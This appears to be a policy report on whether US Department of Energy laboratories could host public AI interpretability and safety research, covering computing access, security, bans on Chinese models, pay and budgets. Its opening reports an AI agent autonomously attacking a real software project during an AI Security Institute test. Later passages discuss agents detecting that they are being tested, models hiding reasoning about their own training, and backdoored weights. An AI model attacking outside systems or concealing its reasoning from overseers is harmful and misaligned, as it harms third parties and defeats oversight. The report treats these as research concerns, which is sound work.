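Isolation also protects the outside world from the model. In July 2026, an AI agent attacked a real software project during a UK AI Security Institute test with internet access. Running the test on a machine with no outside connection would have prevented that attack. The need extends beyond tests. Kelley (2026) reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to government users weeks after one of its advanced models was involved in an autonomous attack.

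Venado would still be an odd place for dangerous experiments with agents. An agent there can't reach the internet, but it shares a network with scientists from three weapons laboratories and is possibly near some of the country's most sensitive data. It would be safer to use a separate machine with no secrets on it and a simulated internet. The simulation would have to be convincing enough that the agent doesn't realise it is being tested. The machine could belong to a national laboratory, but it would not have to.

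CSIS, a security think tank in Washington, raises the opposite worry, that the model would attract attackers to the weapons laboratory. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, by Jacob Wentz, makes the argument roughly like this:

1. Unreleased weights are valuable, and foreign states are already trying to steal from American AI companies.
2. Nuclear weapons systems run on isolated networks, but much of the computing around them is less restricted.
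3. If companies develop AI in those surroundings, a hacker who wants commercial secrets may also find intelligence about nuclear work.
4. The government may not be able to tell the two motives apart, and could treat commercial spying as preparation for an attack on nuclear systems.
5. A theft that would otherwise bring a measured response could then lead to serious retaliation.

Wentz adds that the same danger might deter some thieves, since they too would have to consider retaliation. They would have to believe that the United States would identify them, though, and Wentz acknowledges that attribution is hard. Attackers who find the laboratory too well defended may instead target a university or cloud provider that shares its data.

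Wentz describes a possible risk and cites no breach that came through a laboratory's partnership with an AI company. The argument is strongest for the unclassified systems around a weapons laboratory, where staff might prepare data or write software for the model. It is weaker for Venado itself, whose isolation from the internet removes the easiest routes in, and weaker still for Oak Ridge's open machines, which are not allowed to hold national security information. Wentz recommends better cybersecurity rather than ending the partnerships. But someone choosing where to keep closed weights could extend the argument and prefer a secure building with no connection to nuclear weapons.

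### Lending a model to its critics

Lockwood doubted that AI companies had much reason to work with DOE. The Venado agreement and the eight Pentagon deals weaken that objection, at least where the government wants to use a model. The companies gain a large customer and political goodwill. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) reported that OpenAI presented its agreement as part of an effort to work with the Trump administration and support American leadership.

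A company has less to gain from a study. The researchers might find a hidden fault, publish an embarrassing result or expose a design that competitors would like to copy, and the company's engineers would have to spend time helping them. A company might still agree if it wanted outside evidence for its safety claims, or help with a problem its own staff could not solve. Otherwise the government would have to make the study a condition of a contract, or Congress would have to pass a bill like S. 2938, which would let the energy secretary demand weights.

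Even a willing company could not make Venado useful to most outside scientists. They would need clearances, which can take months or years and which many foreign researchers cannot get. They would also have to submit their papers for review. An outsider could work around this by writing an experiment, trying it on an open-weight model, and sending the code to cleared staff, who would run it on the closed model, check the output for secrets, and send back a summary. If each round took two weeks, a researcher would get 26 rounds a year. That is enough to test a finished method on a new model, but too slow for exploratory work, where she may want to change the experiment ten times in an afternoon.

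Much of this difficulty comes from the classified material that Venado also holds. The weights of o3 are a trade secret, and Los Alamos put them on a classified network to use the model on classified problems. For most interpretability research, a laboratory could instead keep closed weights on an isolated but unclassified machine, let a few vetted staff handle the files, and let a larger group of researchers run experiments with limits on what they could export from the machine. Those researchers would need background checks and confidentiality agreements, but not necessarily permission to see weapons secrets. Los Alamos plans to use one of its next two supercomputers, Mission and Vision, for less classified science, according to Vox. Both will use Nvidia chips, but the Department of Energy has announced no plan to study closed models on either.

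## Access rules: who gets time on the machines and for which models

Suppose four university researchers want to spend a year studying Mistral Large 4, the French open-weight model with a trillion parameters. They would need one node on Lux. If they reserved it day and night, they would use 8,760 node-hours, a quarter of one percent of what the machine offers in a year. They would still have to find a programme that gives time to such a project, get accounts for all four people and get the model approved.

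### Competing for time

DOE gives away most of the time on Frontier and Aurora through two yearly competitions. The larger, called INCITE, awards up to 60 percent of it. Researchers from any country can apply, and they don't need DOE funding. The ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC) is for projects that serve DOE's mission. The directors of the computing centres also hand out some time themselves, mostly so that teams can test their code and prepare a larger proposal. In recent years the three routes have worked roughly like this:

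| Route | What reviewers look for | Timetable | Usual award on Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| INCITE | Scientific merit, and a need for a machine this large | Apply by June, start in January | Hundreds of thousands of node-hours or more |
| ALCC | Value to DOE's mission | Apply in winter, start in July | Hundreds of thousands of node-hours |
| Director's discretion | A sound plan and code that is nearly ready | Apply at any time, hear within weeks | Thousands to low tens of thousands of node-hours |

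Mistral Large 4 would fit on five Frontier nodes with some room to spare. If the team ran it only during working hours, about 2,000 a year, it would use 10,000 node-hours a year. That is about the size of a discretionary award and far too small for INCITE, whose reviewers would ask why the work needed Frontier.

A bigger safety project would suit INCITE better. Training 20 versions of a 7-billion-parameter model that differ only in their training data would take about 730,000 node-hours on Frontier, if the code reached 40 percent of peak speed. But the team would wait six months between applying and starting, which is long enough for a better model to appear and the research question to change.

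NERSC, the Berkeley centre, is another possibility. Its main machine has Nvidia GPUs, which suit the field's software. The archived 2020 version of NERSC's *Policies* let researchers apply if the Office of Science funded their project, or if it was relevant to one of the Office's six research programmes. One of the six covers applied mathematics and computer science, and an interpretability team would probably have to argue that its work is relevant to that programme. NERSC also restricts use to activities that DOE or the NERSC director has authorised, and it can end anyone's access for any reason. Such terms are common at computing centres, but they would give little protection to a team whose findings embarrassed one of DOE's corporate partners.

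It is hard to name an interpretability project that has won time through INCITE or ALCC. The two language-model papers that NERSC's computing supported are not interpretability research, since neither is about why a model behaves as it does.

### DOE's part in the National AI Research Resource

The NSF-led National AI Research Resource looks like a more natural route, because it exists to give AI researchers computing. DOE joined its pilot in January 2024. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE Advancing Safe and Secure AI Research Infrastructure* (2024), the department agreed to lead the secure part jointly with the National Institutes of Health, for research on data that needs protection. NSF listed AI safety among the subjects of the first 35 projects when it announced them in May 2024, but most of the projects ran on NSF's own systems.

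The U.S. Department of Energy's contribution is of limited use to this team. The department's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR)* lists two computing resources, Summit and the Argonne AI Testbed. Summit was due to run only until October 2024. The testbed offers unusual AI chips from Cerebras, Graphcore, Groq and SambaNova. These interest people who study chips, but interpretability researchers would have to rewrite much of their software to use them.

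The CITADEL framework, which was available to Summit's users, is worth copying. Oak Ridge built it with the Department of Veterans Affairs to analyse veterans' health records at scale while protecting privacy. Closed model weights differ from health records, but CITADEL is evidence that Oak Ridge can protect sensitive files on an unclassified supercomputer.

### The two halves of Lux

Lux is the best of these machines for the team's purposes, but none of its time is open to ordinary academic competition. OLCF dedicates half of Lux's 3.5 million node-hours a year to the Genesis Mission and reserves the other half for paying partners, public or private. DOE's user facilities usually provide free computing time in return for publication, but that arrangement does not apply to the paid half.

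A paying partner must buy at least 175,000 node-hours for each six-month commitment. In node-years that is

$$\frac{175{,}000}{8{,}760} \approx 20$$

or 20 times what the team wants, and the team would have to use it within six months. It could run 40 nodes throughout, or 400 nodes for 18 days. Even the ten teams imagined earlier, each with its own copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro on three nodes, would use only 131,000 node-hours in six months and fall short of the minimum.

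The cost depends on DOE's user-facility rate. At an assumed $1 per GPU-hour, the minimum purchase would cost $1.4 million, compared with $70,000 for one node for a year. The paid half is 875,000 node-hours every six months, enough for only five partners buying the minimum, and AMD uses some of that for its own development and testing.

OLCF lets partners spend their hours on jobs of any size, down to a single node. A foundation or a group of universities could therefore buy one block and divide it among 40 small teams. AMD also gives some of its reserved time to new partners and helps them tune their software. It might sponsor an interpretability group, since it would benefit if more of the field's tools ran on its chips.

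Otherwise the team would have to enter through the Genesis Mission, which mostly prioritises science and energy. DOE's $293 million call for Genesis projects invites teams from the laboratories, industry and universities. According to Govly, a procurement site, what appears to be the same call requires partners to share the cost, do the work mainly in the United States, and give the government unlimited rights to the resulting data and AI models. A team that planned to publish everything would hardly mind the last condition, but it would have more trouble finding a Genesis project whose members want an interpretability group.

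### Queues and running services

Most supercomputers use a batch queue. A user submits a job, and a scheduler starts it when enough nodes are free and releases the nodes when it ends. This is efficient for a climate simulation that runs unattended for days, but interpretability research often consists of short experiments that each depend on the result of the last.

A series of ten five-minute experiments takes almost 21 hours if each one waits two hours in the queue. If the model is already loaded and ready, the series takes 50 minutes plus the researcher's thinking time. She could request nodes for a whole afternoon and wait only once, but she wouldn't know which afternoon she would get. Frontier's ordinary queue has also favoured very large jobs and has stopped jobs on fewer than 92 nodes after two hours.

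Argonne already runs a text service of the better kind. ALCF reserves ten nodes of a small cluster called Sophia for language models. Five nodes keep popular models loaded at all times, and the other five rotate through the rest. A user who asks for a model that isn't loaded may wait 10 to 15 minutes, or longer if the cluster is busy. The service unloads such a model after two idle hours. For bigger jobs, users with an Argonne allocation can submit a file of up to 150,000 requests.

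The service would not currently meet the team's needs. Users can get a model's written answers or an "embedding", a single list of numbers that summarises a passage, but they cannot record or change activations layer by layer. According to *New AI Inference Service Now Ready for Science at Argonne* (Woodie, 2026), the service is for scientists affiliated with DOE's laboratories and the Genesis Mission, so the team would also need an affiliated collaborator. But ALCF invites requests for private deployments, and an engineer could in principle set one up with access to the model's internals.

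Lux makes this easier because it supports both an ordinary batch scheduler and Kubernetes, which keeps programs running and restarts them when they fail. OLCF plans to divide the nodes between the two systems according to demand. A laboratory could keep Mistral Large 4 loaded on one node and let researchers send it small experiments all day. Somebody would still have to write the software that runs each researcher's code without disturbing the others', and the node would use up hours even while idle. If the team worked 2,000 hours a year, its node would be idle 77 percent of the time, which is a good reason for several teams to share it.

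### Accounts, nationality and export controls

The computing centre verifies each person's identity before they can log in. Foreign nationals also go through a DOE review of their citizenship, employer and planned work, even for unclassified research. A Chinese citizen among the four researchers can still use an open-science machine, but may get an account weeks after the others.

The weapons laboratories are much stricter. Since April 2025, federal law has barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba from their non-public areas unless the energy secretary grants a waiver. Govly's summary of the Genesis call describes a separate, general ban on foreign entities. This ban appears to apply to organisations, so it could exclude the UK AI Security Institute but not necessarily a foreign student at an American university.

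Export controls restrict which technical information may go to foreigners, including foreigners working in the United States. They should cause this team little trouble, since published papers and openly released weights generally fall outside them, but a company's unpublished weights may not. Lux, like Frontier, has the security controls for export-controlled software and data, and OLCF plans to add support for the stricter rules on military technology. A project that used those controls would have to check whether each member's nationality allowed access to the project's material, and might have to exclude some members.

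### Chinese models

DOE has banned at least one Chinese developer's products from its systems. This is the most awkward rule because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. The team avoided it by choosing a French model.

The DeepSeek ban began with a March 28, 2025 memorandum to DOE's chief information officers. Wilcox (2025), in *Department of Energy Guidance on DeepSeek Flow-Down Requirements*, passed it on to every subcontractor of Idaho National Laboratory and told them to report any DeepSeek product on a DOE device or one that could reach DOE's network. LLNL's checklist for staff who want to run a downloaded model treats DeepSeek as a "hard stop" even when a user has only the open weights.

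The ban can also reach universities through DOE funding. In August 2025, the University of Idaho blocked DeepSeek across its networks to protect its DOE research. *DeepSeek Access Restrictions Memo August 2025* (Ewart and Nomura, 2025) applied the prohibition to any equipment bought with DOE funds, but mentioned that DOE might authorise limited exceptions. A professor with a DOE-funded server could therefore be unable to study DeepSeek even in her own department.

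The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) later issued a wider order. *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* (Nagle, 2026) reported its publication in October. The order requires civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them, but it allows agencies to request exceptions and exempts national security systems (Bot Mutiny, *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI*, 2026). Private companies and individuals may still use the products (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026). Lawyers could argue over whether a contractor-run supercomputer belongs to a civilian agency, but the answer doesn't matter for DeepSeek because DOE has its own ban.

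The DHS order could also matter for other models, because it extends to third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". Kimi K2's design closely follows DeepSeek's, so a cautious official might apply the phrase to the Kimi family, though that would probably be a misreading. Mistral Large 3 also has a very similar design, and it was in the catalogue that ALCF (2026) presented in August.

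The DOE guidance that these institutions describe names DeepSeek but not Kimi, GLM or Qwen. Each laboratory's security officers seem to decide whether those three may be used. LLNL's checklist covers where a model was developed, whether its training data has a clear origin, and whether its developer trained it on the output of a banned model. A user who doesn't know the answers must stop and ask. Chinese developers often train on one another's outputs and rarely publish their data, so few of their models would pass without a discussion.

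Argonne may be applying a stricter policy in practice. An earlier ALCF list of the service's models included six of Alibaba's Qwen models, one with 235 billion parameters. The later list has no Chinese models. This could be routine removal of old models, since some old Llama and Mistral models are gone too, but the later list includes newer versions of Llama and Mistral and none of Qwen.

DOE's general policy on generative AI is more permissive. *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (U.S. Department of Energy, 2025) exempts basic and applied research, unless the aim is to develop particular AI applications for the department or the nation. A study of why a model refuses requests should be exempt. Existing security rules still apply to exempt research, and DOE may have replaced the policy since December 2025.

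The security worry is partly reasonable. A chat service in China receives whatever its users type, but a file of weights on an isolated node can't send data out. The danger comes mainly from code that accompanies the weights and from faults that someone may have trained into them. To guard against malicious code, LLNL advises using file formats that hold only numbers and running the model in a sandbox without outgoing internet access. Hidden faults are harder to rule out, and finding them is one purpose of interpretability research. A ban on studying the weights therefore blocks some of the work that could show whether the ban is necessary.

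An exception for sandboxed research would solve most of this. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025 from downloaded weights. Without an exception, research on particular models would suffer more than research on methods. A team could develop a new probe on Mistral Large 4, but it would need GLM-5.3 itself to find out whether that model considers its own future training without writing those thoughts down.

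### DOE's call for open-weight models

DOE's longer-term answer is to get American models. On August 7, 2026, the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) launched the Genesis Open Models Initiative to seek open-weight models, scientific data and help with fine-tuning from companies, universities and research institutions. DOE wants models with "transparent provenance", which few leading models from any country have. The American company Arcee is building the first model, Genesis-Science-1. Arcee's largest earlier model has 400 billion parameters, well under half as many as Mistral Large 4.

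The U.S. Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* gives practical reasons for preferring open weights. A laboratory can run the model on its own machines, adapt it, and keep one version for years without depending on a company's service. Safety researchers want the same things, especially the ability to keep a version, because they can't repeat an experiment on a model that its owner has withdrawn.

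The initiative also gives outsiders a way in that doesn't require a computing award. Through its portal, the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) accepts tests, scoring rubrics and training environments as well as data. Reviewers check each offer in five stages:

- scientific fit
- rights and handling of the material
- whether experts and evaluations are ready
- technical integration
- final selection

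Selected contributors work with the people building the model and can evaluate it early. A safety team could offer a test of whether the model invents a result when a simulation fails. DOE is particularly interested in scientific work that standard tests cover poorly, so it might favor such an offer.

Early evaluation does not by itself give the team access to the model's internals, but the team could download the weights after release. DOE plans to publish them with a technical report and some demonstrations. The plan does not mention the training data or the copies of the model saved during training, which researchers would need to trace the source of a fault. DOE expected new application rounds about every three months, so if it keeps to that schedule, a team could next request the data and saved copies in February 2027.

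## Workforce data: expertise, pay and research culture

Lockwood called the workforce the biggest hurdle for public AI. DOE would find it very hard to staff a rival to OpenAI, but hosting interpretability research is a much smaller job. A laboratory would need engineers who can keep a large model running and give outsiders access to its activations, plus a few researchers who know which experiments are worth doing. If that came to ten people, the laboratory would still have to find ten good ones and keep them.

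The usual head counts are little help in judging whether the national laboratories could host public AI safety and interpretability research. According to the findings in the U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act*, the lapsed bill behind FASST, the laboratories have over 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, but that total includes people who study batteries, particle physics and warheads. The Department of Energy (2025) counted more than 1,500 participants when nine laboratories held an "AI Jam" with OpenAI, but the participants were exploring how AI could support their own research, which doesn't require knowing how a model works internally.

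### Advertised pay

Job postings are better evidence because they show what an employer offers for particular skills. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Machine Learning Software Developer* (2026) lists two pay levels for a developer who would build language-model agents to study threats to critical systems. The laboratory's *Research Scientist* posting, in computer vision and machine learning, gave almost the same overall pay range. The laboratory pays its postdoctoral AI researchers a fixed rate for at most three years. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Senior Artificial Intelligence Research Scientist (Scientist 4)* is for a group that applies AI to nuclear deterrence. Anthropic's *Research Scientist, Interpretability* is for the kind of work a public programme would want.

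| Job | Advertised pay per year |
|---|---|
| Livermore, postdoctoral AI researcher | $123,048 |
| Livermore, machine-learning developer, lower level | $146,340–$185,544 |
| Livermore, machine-learning developer, higher level | $175,530–$222,564 |
| Los Alamos, senior AI research scientist | $150,300–$260,800 |
| Anthropic, interpretability research scientist | $350,000–$850,000 |

The bottom of Anthropic's pay range is $89,200 above the top of the Los Alamos range. The Los Alamos job also requires a master's degree and 12 years of experience, or an equivalent combination, while Anthropic requires at least a bachelor's degree or the equivalent. Living costs don't explain the pay gap with Livermore, which is in the same expensive region as Anthropic's San Francisco office.

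Anthropic's posting is undated, and the work it calls most recent is from 2025, so the company may pay differently now. One company's pay also can't represent the whole industry's. But there is a large gap even without the $850,000 figure. Another undated Anthropic posting, for a safety research job, listed a base salary of $315,000 to $340,000 plus equity, still well above what Los Alamos offers a senior scientist.

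Closing the pay gap for ten people would cost little by the standards of supercomputing. At the middle of each pay range, they would together earn about $6 million a year at Anthropic and $2.1 million at Los Alamos. Both the House and the Senate proposed $260 million for Oak Ridge's computing facility for fiscal year 2025, according to the *Public Meeting Minutes* (2024) of the Advanced Scientific Computing Advisory Committee, which advises DOE on computing. The pay difference of about $3.9 million is about 1.5 percent of that amount.

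Pay rules are a bigger obstacle than the amount of money. For *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2024), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, interviewed the six contractors that run seven NNSA sites. The contractors compare their jobs with similar ones in approved salary surveys, which limits the raises they may give. One contractor said it could match competitors on base salary but not on bonuses or stock options. The postings suggest that it could no longer match base salary for AI researchers either.

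A contractor that wants to change pay or benefits for its broader workforce needs NNSA's approval, which one contractor said could take three to six months. NNSA aims to decide within 60 days of an official request, but it had not tracked how long its decisions took. A laboratory could ask for an exception covering only ten AI researchers, but its senior weapons designers might object to earning a third as much.

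### Vacancies and departures

The weapons sites have mostly kept their posts filled. GAO found that the contractors that track staffing levels reached at least 93 percent of their planned staffing in every fiscal year from 2018 to 2022. Candidates accepted between 80 and 93 percent of job offers. Yearly attrition, the share of employees who leave, ranged from 5.3 percent to over 12 percent. It rose in 2021 and 2022, when Americans were quitting jobs in record numbers, and fell to around 8 percent in 2023 after NNSA allowed mid-year raises.

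At 8 percent a year, about two thirds of a team would still be there after five years:

$$0.92^5 \approx 0.66$$

Attrition at that rate would be fine for a research programme, but these figures cover everyone from physicists to technicians at production plants. AI researchers have better offers elsewhere than most of these employees, and could be leaving much faster without noticeably affecting the average. Sandia has about 14,000 employees, so if five AI researchers left, its attrition rate would rise by less than 0.04 percentage points.

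Comparisons with private industry can overstate how well the laboratories retain staff. The annual separation rate in professional and business services was 58 to 65 percent over the same period, but that rate includes temporary and seasonal workers. When one NNSA contractor included its temporary staff, its separation rate more than doubled, to about 25 percent.

In 2024 NNSA did not collect data on how long its contractors took to fill certain positions, or the results of their exit surveys. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026) reported that NNSA had gathered initial estimates of its science and engineering workforce needs for the next 20 years but had never fully assessed them. NNSA has since outlined steps to do so. Neither audit covers Oak Ridge, Argonne or Berkeley, which would be more natural hosts for open research.

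The budget and staffing changes of 2025 and 2026 heavily affected DOE's own employees. In fiscal year 2025, 409 federal staff left the office that cleans up old nuclear sites, and GAO found that 76 percent of them took deferred resignation, a government-wide offer to federal employees. Laboratory scientists could not take that offer because they work for contractors. GAO put NNSA's contractor workforce at about 59,000 in 2026, up from 55,000 in the earlier audit, although the newer figure includes an extra site. These figures do not suggest a mass departure from the weapons laboratories, but they also do not measure changes in AI teams or at the Office of Science laboratories.

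Budget changes can also harm a lab's workforce before anyone loses a job. Lockwood argues in his notes that 8 percent swings in government research budgets signal a lack of commitment and make people harder to keep. For example, Livermore's developer job lasts six years at most, and a permanent employee who takes it may keep that status only "should funding allow".

### The target of 500 researchers

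In Executive Order 14110, President Biden directed DOE, in coordination with NSF, to start a pilot to enhance existing training programmes, "with the goal of training 500 new researchers by 2025" (quoted in AIwire, 2024).

The Department of Energy's (DOE's) visible output was a website, *Supercharging America's AI Workforce*, which lists training programmes that DOE and NSF already supported and predicts that the pilot will train more than 500 people by 2025. In September 2024 Helena Fu, who directed the DOE office coordinating much of the work under the order, described the pilot to the advisory committee as a way to consolidate resources and share training opportunities. Her office had no budget of its own at the time.

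Neither account includes a count of people trained, so it is unclear whether DOE met the target. Even a count would be hard to interpret, because the pilot built on existing programmes and the 500 might include students who would have spent the summer at Argonne anyway. President Trump revoked the order three weeks after the deadline if "by 2025" means by the start of that year, or eleven months before it if it means by the end.

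The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Request for Information (RFI)* (2026) calls for training 100,000 American scientists and engineers over the next decade in both AI and a scientific or engineering subject. More than 270 respondents sent advice on how to do it, and several, including Rutgers University and Savannah River National Laboratory, wanted responsible AI in the curriculum. But someone who has learned to design alloys with AI may not be able to find a fault hidden in a language model, and a public interpretability programme would gain more from a few dozen people trained to do that than from thousands trained for other work.

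### Papers, grants and products

Pay is only part of why people choose an employer. In his reply to DOE, Lockwood argued that laboratories judge many researchers by the papers they publish and the grants they win, while companies reward them for contributing to products people use. A laboratory scientist therefore spends time writing proposals and sitting on review panels. When a laboratory and a company work together, the scientist wants a novel result to publish, while the company's engineer has a customer deadline.

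The laboratories' incentives may suit interpretability better, because outsiders can't check a safety claim that stays inside a company, and a scientist who needs papers has a strong reason to publish. But in its posting, Anthropic asks researchers to communicate results publicly and to enjoy writing them up "even when they're null", which doesn't fit Lockwood's contrast very well. Anthropic can still decide case by case what to release, and a laboratory studying open-weight models would have less reason to withhold anything.

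The grant system is a worse fit. In fiscal year 2024, one DOE competition for AI research in science drew over 500 preliminary proposals and led to 11 awards. If each proposal took one scientist a week, applicants spent about ten working years in total. At the higher level, Livermore's developer has to help attract money from sponsors, and the Los Alamos scientist also has to secure research funding. Scientists who need sponsors will tend to study what those sponsors want, and sponsors at a weapons laboratory are unlikely to want research on why chatbots flatter their users.

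Judging staff by their papers also undervalues some of the most useful work, such as adapting interpretability software to AMD chips, keeping it working as new models arrive and helping outsiders use it, because little of this counts as a new discovery. Lockwood notes that companies have a much higher ratio of engineers doing technical work to managers, and Anthropic expects everyone on its interpretability team to write code. A laboratory could follow these companies' example by promoting people for software that outside teams use and for careful replications of other people's experiments. Texas State University made a related suggestion when it urged DOE to document negative results.

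### Citizenship and clearances

Interpretability is an international field, and most of the advertised weapons-laboratory jobs are closed to non-citizens. The developer hired at Livermore must obtain a Q clearance, which requires US citizenship. The vision post in Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Research Scientist* (2026) also requires access to compartmented intelligence. Los Alamos warns that dual citizens may not be eligible for some additional kinds of access. Anthropic sponsors visas and retains an immigration lawyer, though it can't get a visa for every candidate.

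Foreign-born researchers who have become citizens can apply for a clearance, so the rule excludes fewer people than it may seem to. Other conditions put off some citizens too, such as the background investigation, random drug tests and areas where employees can't carry a phone. Suppose 40 percent of suitable candidates aren't citizens, and 30 percent of the remainder would refuse those conditions. The laboratory could then recruit from

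$$0.6 \times 0.7 = 0.42$$

or 42 percent of the pool, and most of them could earn more elsewhere. The shares are invented, but the two losses multiply in the same way whatever the real numbers are.

Office of Science laboratories can hire foreign nationals for unclassified work, but they must consider DOE's risk matrix, which sorts research topics into green, yellow and red zones. Green topics are open to collaboration, yellow topics need further review, and red topics need approval at the under secretary level. DOE treats AI as a sensitive technology, but the zone depends on the particular AI topic.

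Harriet Kung, then acting director of the Office of Science, told the advisory committee in September 2024 that no rule singled out a nationality and that DOE had approved people from "countries of concern". Kung also said that the American talent pipeline relies on international researchers. Committee members worried that scientists might abandon collaborations because the rules looked too complicated, but this effect had not been measured. Federal restrictions at the weapons laboratories have tightened since then.

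All this favours putting a public programme at Oak Ridge, Argonne or Berkeley, where people who study open-weight models would not need a clearance.

### What the laboratories' own experts could contribute

The laboratories are strongest in skills that many interpretability researchers most lack: operating thousands of GPUs, diagnosing failures and moving huge amounts of data. A public service for studying models would need much of this expertise. BigDATAwire's *Our Shared AI Future* (2025) reports that Hal Finkel, who directs computing research at DOE, said at a 2025 conference that the department wanted to build on its supercomputing expertise.

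The weapons laboratories have long experience in judging how far to trust a complicated model. The United States has not carried out a nuclear explosive test since 1992, so scientists assess warheads by combining simulations with data from old tests and from new experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. A central tool is uncertainty quantification, in which scientists vary the inputs they are unsure of, run the simulation many times, compare the results with experiments, and report a range instead of a single answer.

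Interpretability papers could use more of this. Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 harmful prompts, and 60 of another 100 after a researcher deletes its representation of being tested. The refusal rate has apparently fallen by 20 percentage points, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100} + \frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{100}} \approx 0.063$$

The 95 percent range for the drop is therefore roughly 8 to 32 points. A specialist in uncertainty would then ask about sources of error that the formula leaves out. For example, the prompts may not resemble real requests, or deleting a random direction may have the same effect.

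The experience won't transfer completely, because a warhead simulation starts from physical laws that scientists understand fairly well, and nobody has equivalent laws for a language model. Still, Los Alamos accepts expertise in uncertainty quantification, explainable machine learning or robustness testing for its senior AI job, so its managers evidently see these subjects as related.

A direct test would be better evidence of skill than any of the workforce data. An outside group could train a hidden fault into an open-weight model and give copies to a laboratory team, a university team and a company team, with equal computing time. If the laboratory team found the fault as often as the others, its members' backgrounds in other fields, such as plasma physics, wouldn't matter much.

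### Borrowing researchers

Laboratories can bring in some of the experts they need without employing them. Respondents to DOE's 2026 request for information suggested joint appointments, rotating residencies and staff exchanges. The Coalition for Academic Scientific Computation's *Response to DOE RFI*, on behalf of more than 108 research universities and federal computing centres, proposed sabbaticals in industry and sending laboratory staff to teach at universities for up to a semester. Visitors can stay on their university's or company's payroll, which avoids much of the salary problem.

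Some evidence suggests that sharing people works. Argonne already shares Globus Labs, the group behind the attention-head studies, with the University of Chicago. Katie Antypas, a Berkeley Lab employee, directs NSF's office for advanced computing infrastructure, so DOE staff already move between institutions. She told the 2025 conference that the workforce was the "huge challenge" in AI.

In his notes, Lockwood suggests either giving ambitious people more room to advance, through sabbaticals and joint appointments, or planning for constant turnover. He labels the second approach "Give up", and the laboratories already follow it in postdoctoral programmes tied to new supercomputers. It could suit interpretability quite well. A researcher might spend two years at Argonne, publish several papers and leave for Anthropic with a better understanding of how to test its models.

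Turnover works only if people can start quickly. A two-year visitor who waits three months for an account loses an eighth of the visit, and one who waits a year for a clearance loses half. The laboratory would also need permanent engineers who know how its systems work. Visitors from AI companies can have conflicts of interest. For example, someone who owns shares in OpenAI shouldn't lead a study of an OpenAI model.

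Some safety researchers accept lower pay for public work, but it is uncertain how many would. Paul Christiano, who had once led a safety team at OpenAI, joined the US AI Safety Institute in 2024, but nobody counts the people who never applied for such jobs. The laboratories' high acceptance rates also leave out everyone whom the salary or location had already discouraged. An institute that tests companies' newest models can also offer researchers access to those models. A laboratory studying open-weight models can't, and a large computer might not make up for that.

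### Fewer specialists, with AI agents

AI agents now do part of the work of AI research, so a laboratory may need fewer specialists than it would have needed a few years ago. If a fraction *f* of a researcher's time goes to tasks that agents make *s* times faster, the human time needed for a study falls to

$$T = (1 - f) + \frac{f}{s}$$

of what it was. Suppose 60 percent of the work is writing code and running experiments, and agents cut the human time for that to a tenth. Then *T* is 0.46, and five people could do the work of ten. Even if agents made those tasks take no time at all, the other 40 percent would still need four people.

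The best first task for agents is probably adapting software to AMD or Intel chips. An agent can rewrite the code, run it and compare the activations with those from an Nvidia machine, and people can easily check whether the numbers agree within rounding error. This would spare the laboratories some of their hardest engineering. It is harder to check whether a feature really represents deception, because there is often no known answer to compare with. Agents can produce convincing but false explanations faster than people can check them, so the remaining specialists would need to be good sceptics.

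The laboratories shouldn't expect to catch up with the companies by using these agents, because the companies have them too and usually get the best ones first. The laboratories can host public research without catching up if they run a reliable service and judge experiments competently. As agents improve, a smaller team can do that.

The laboratory would still depend on another organization's model for its agents. The government has already ordered agencies to stop using one leading company's tools, and a classified machine can run only what its owners have installed. An open-weight agent on the laboratory's own nodes would avoid both problems, but it would be somewhat less capable and would use node-hours that the researchers want for their experiments.

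## Budgets and precedents: whether weapons work would redirect safety research

A weapons laboratory could hire good interpretability researchers and still lose them to other work on the same site. Nobody would have to order the change. It could happen like this:

1. Most of the laboratory's money comes from weapons programmes, so managers look for AI projects those programmes will pay for.
2. The projects use secret information, so they move to classified machines.
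3. Managers promote the people who contribute most to the main mission.
4. Over several years, the team turns from explaining models to building tools for weapons design, hacking and intelligence, and publishes less and less.

Each step is plausible. The evidence is good on money and secrecy but thin on promotion.

### Where the money comes from

Congress gave NNSA $25.40 billion for fiscal year 2026, including $20.38 billion for nuclear weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). The Office of Science received $8.4 billion, according to the House Appropriations Committee.

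The Trump administration wanted to widen the gap between weapons and science funding in 2027. It requested $27.44 billion for weapons, 35 percent more than the year before. Figures from the House Appropriations Committee Democrats imply a request of about $7.1 billion for science, a cut of about 15 percent. The House committee's bill makes smaller changes, with $22.07 billion for weapons and a small increase for science, to $8.525 billion. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the last five of its bills only in mid-November, so the final figures were not yet settled at that point.

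The request would affect the laboratories very differently. Most of the figures below come from the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification Laboratory Tables* (2026). Sandia's share uses a weapons total from *Sandia National Laboratories FY 2027 Congressional Budget Request* (2026), compiled by the advocacy group Nuclear Watch New Mexico.

| Laboratory | DOE funding, 2026 | DOE funding requested for 2027 | Weapons share of the request |
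|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | $5.13 billion | $6.75 billion | 89% |
| Livermore | $2.65 billion | $3.20 billion | 89% |
| Sandia | $3.21 billion | $3.98 billion | about 88% |
| Argonne | $0.91 billion | $0.75 billion | 3% |

In the 2026 budget request, weapons work accounts for 85 percent of funding at Los Alamos, 87 percent at Livermore and 1.4 percent at Argonne. The request would cut funding by 16 percent at Oak Ridge and 20 percent at Berkeley.

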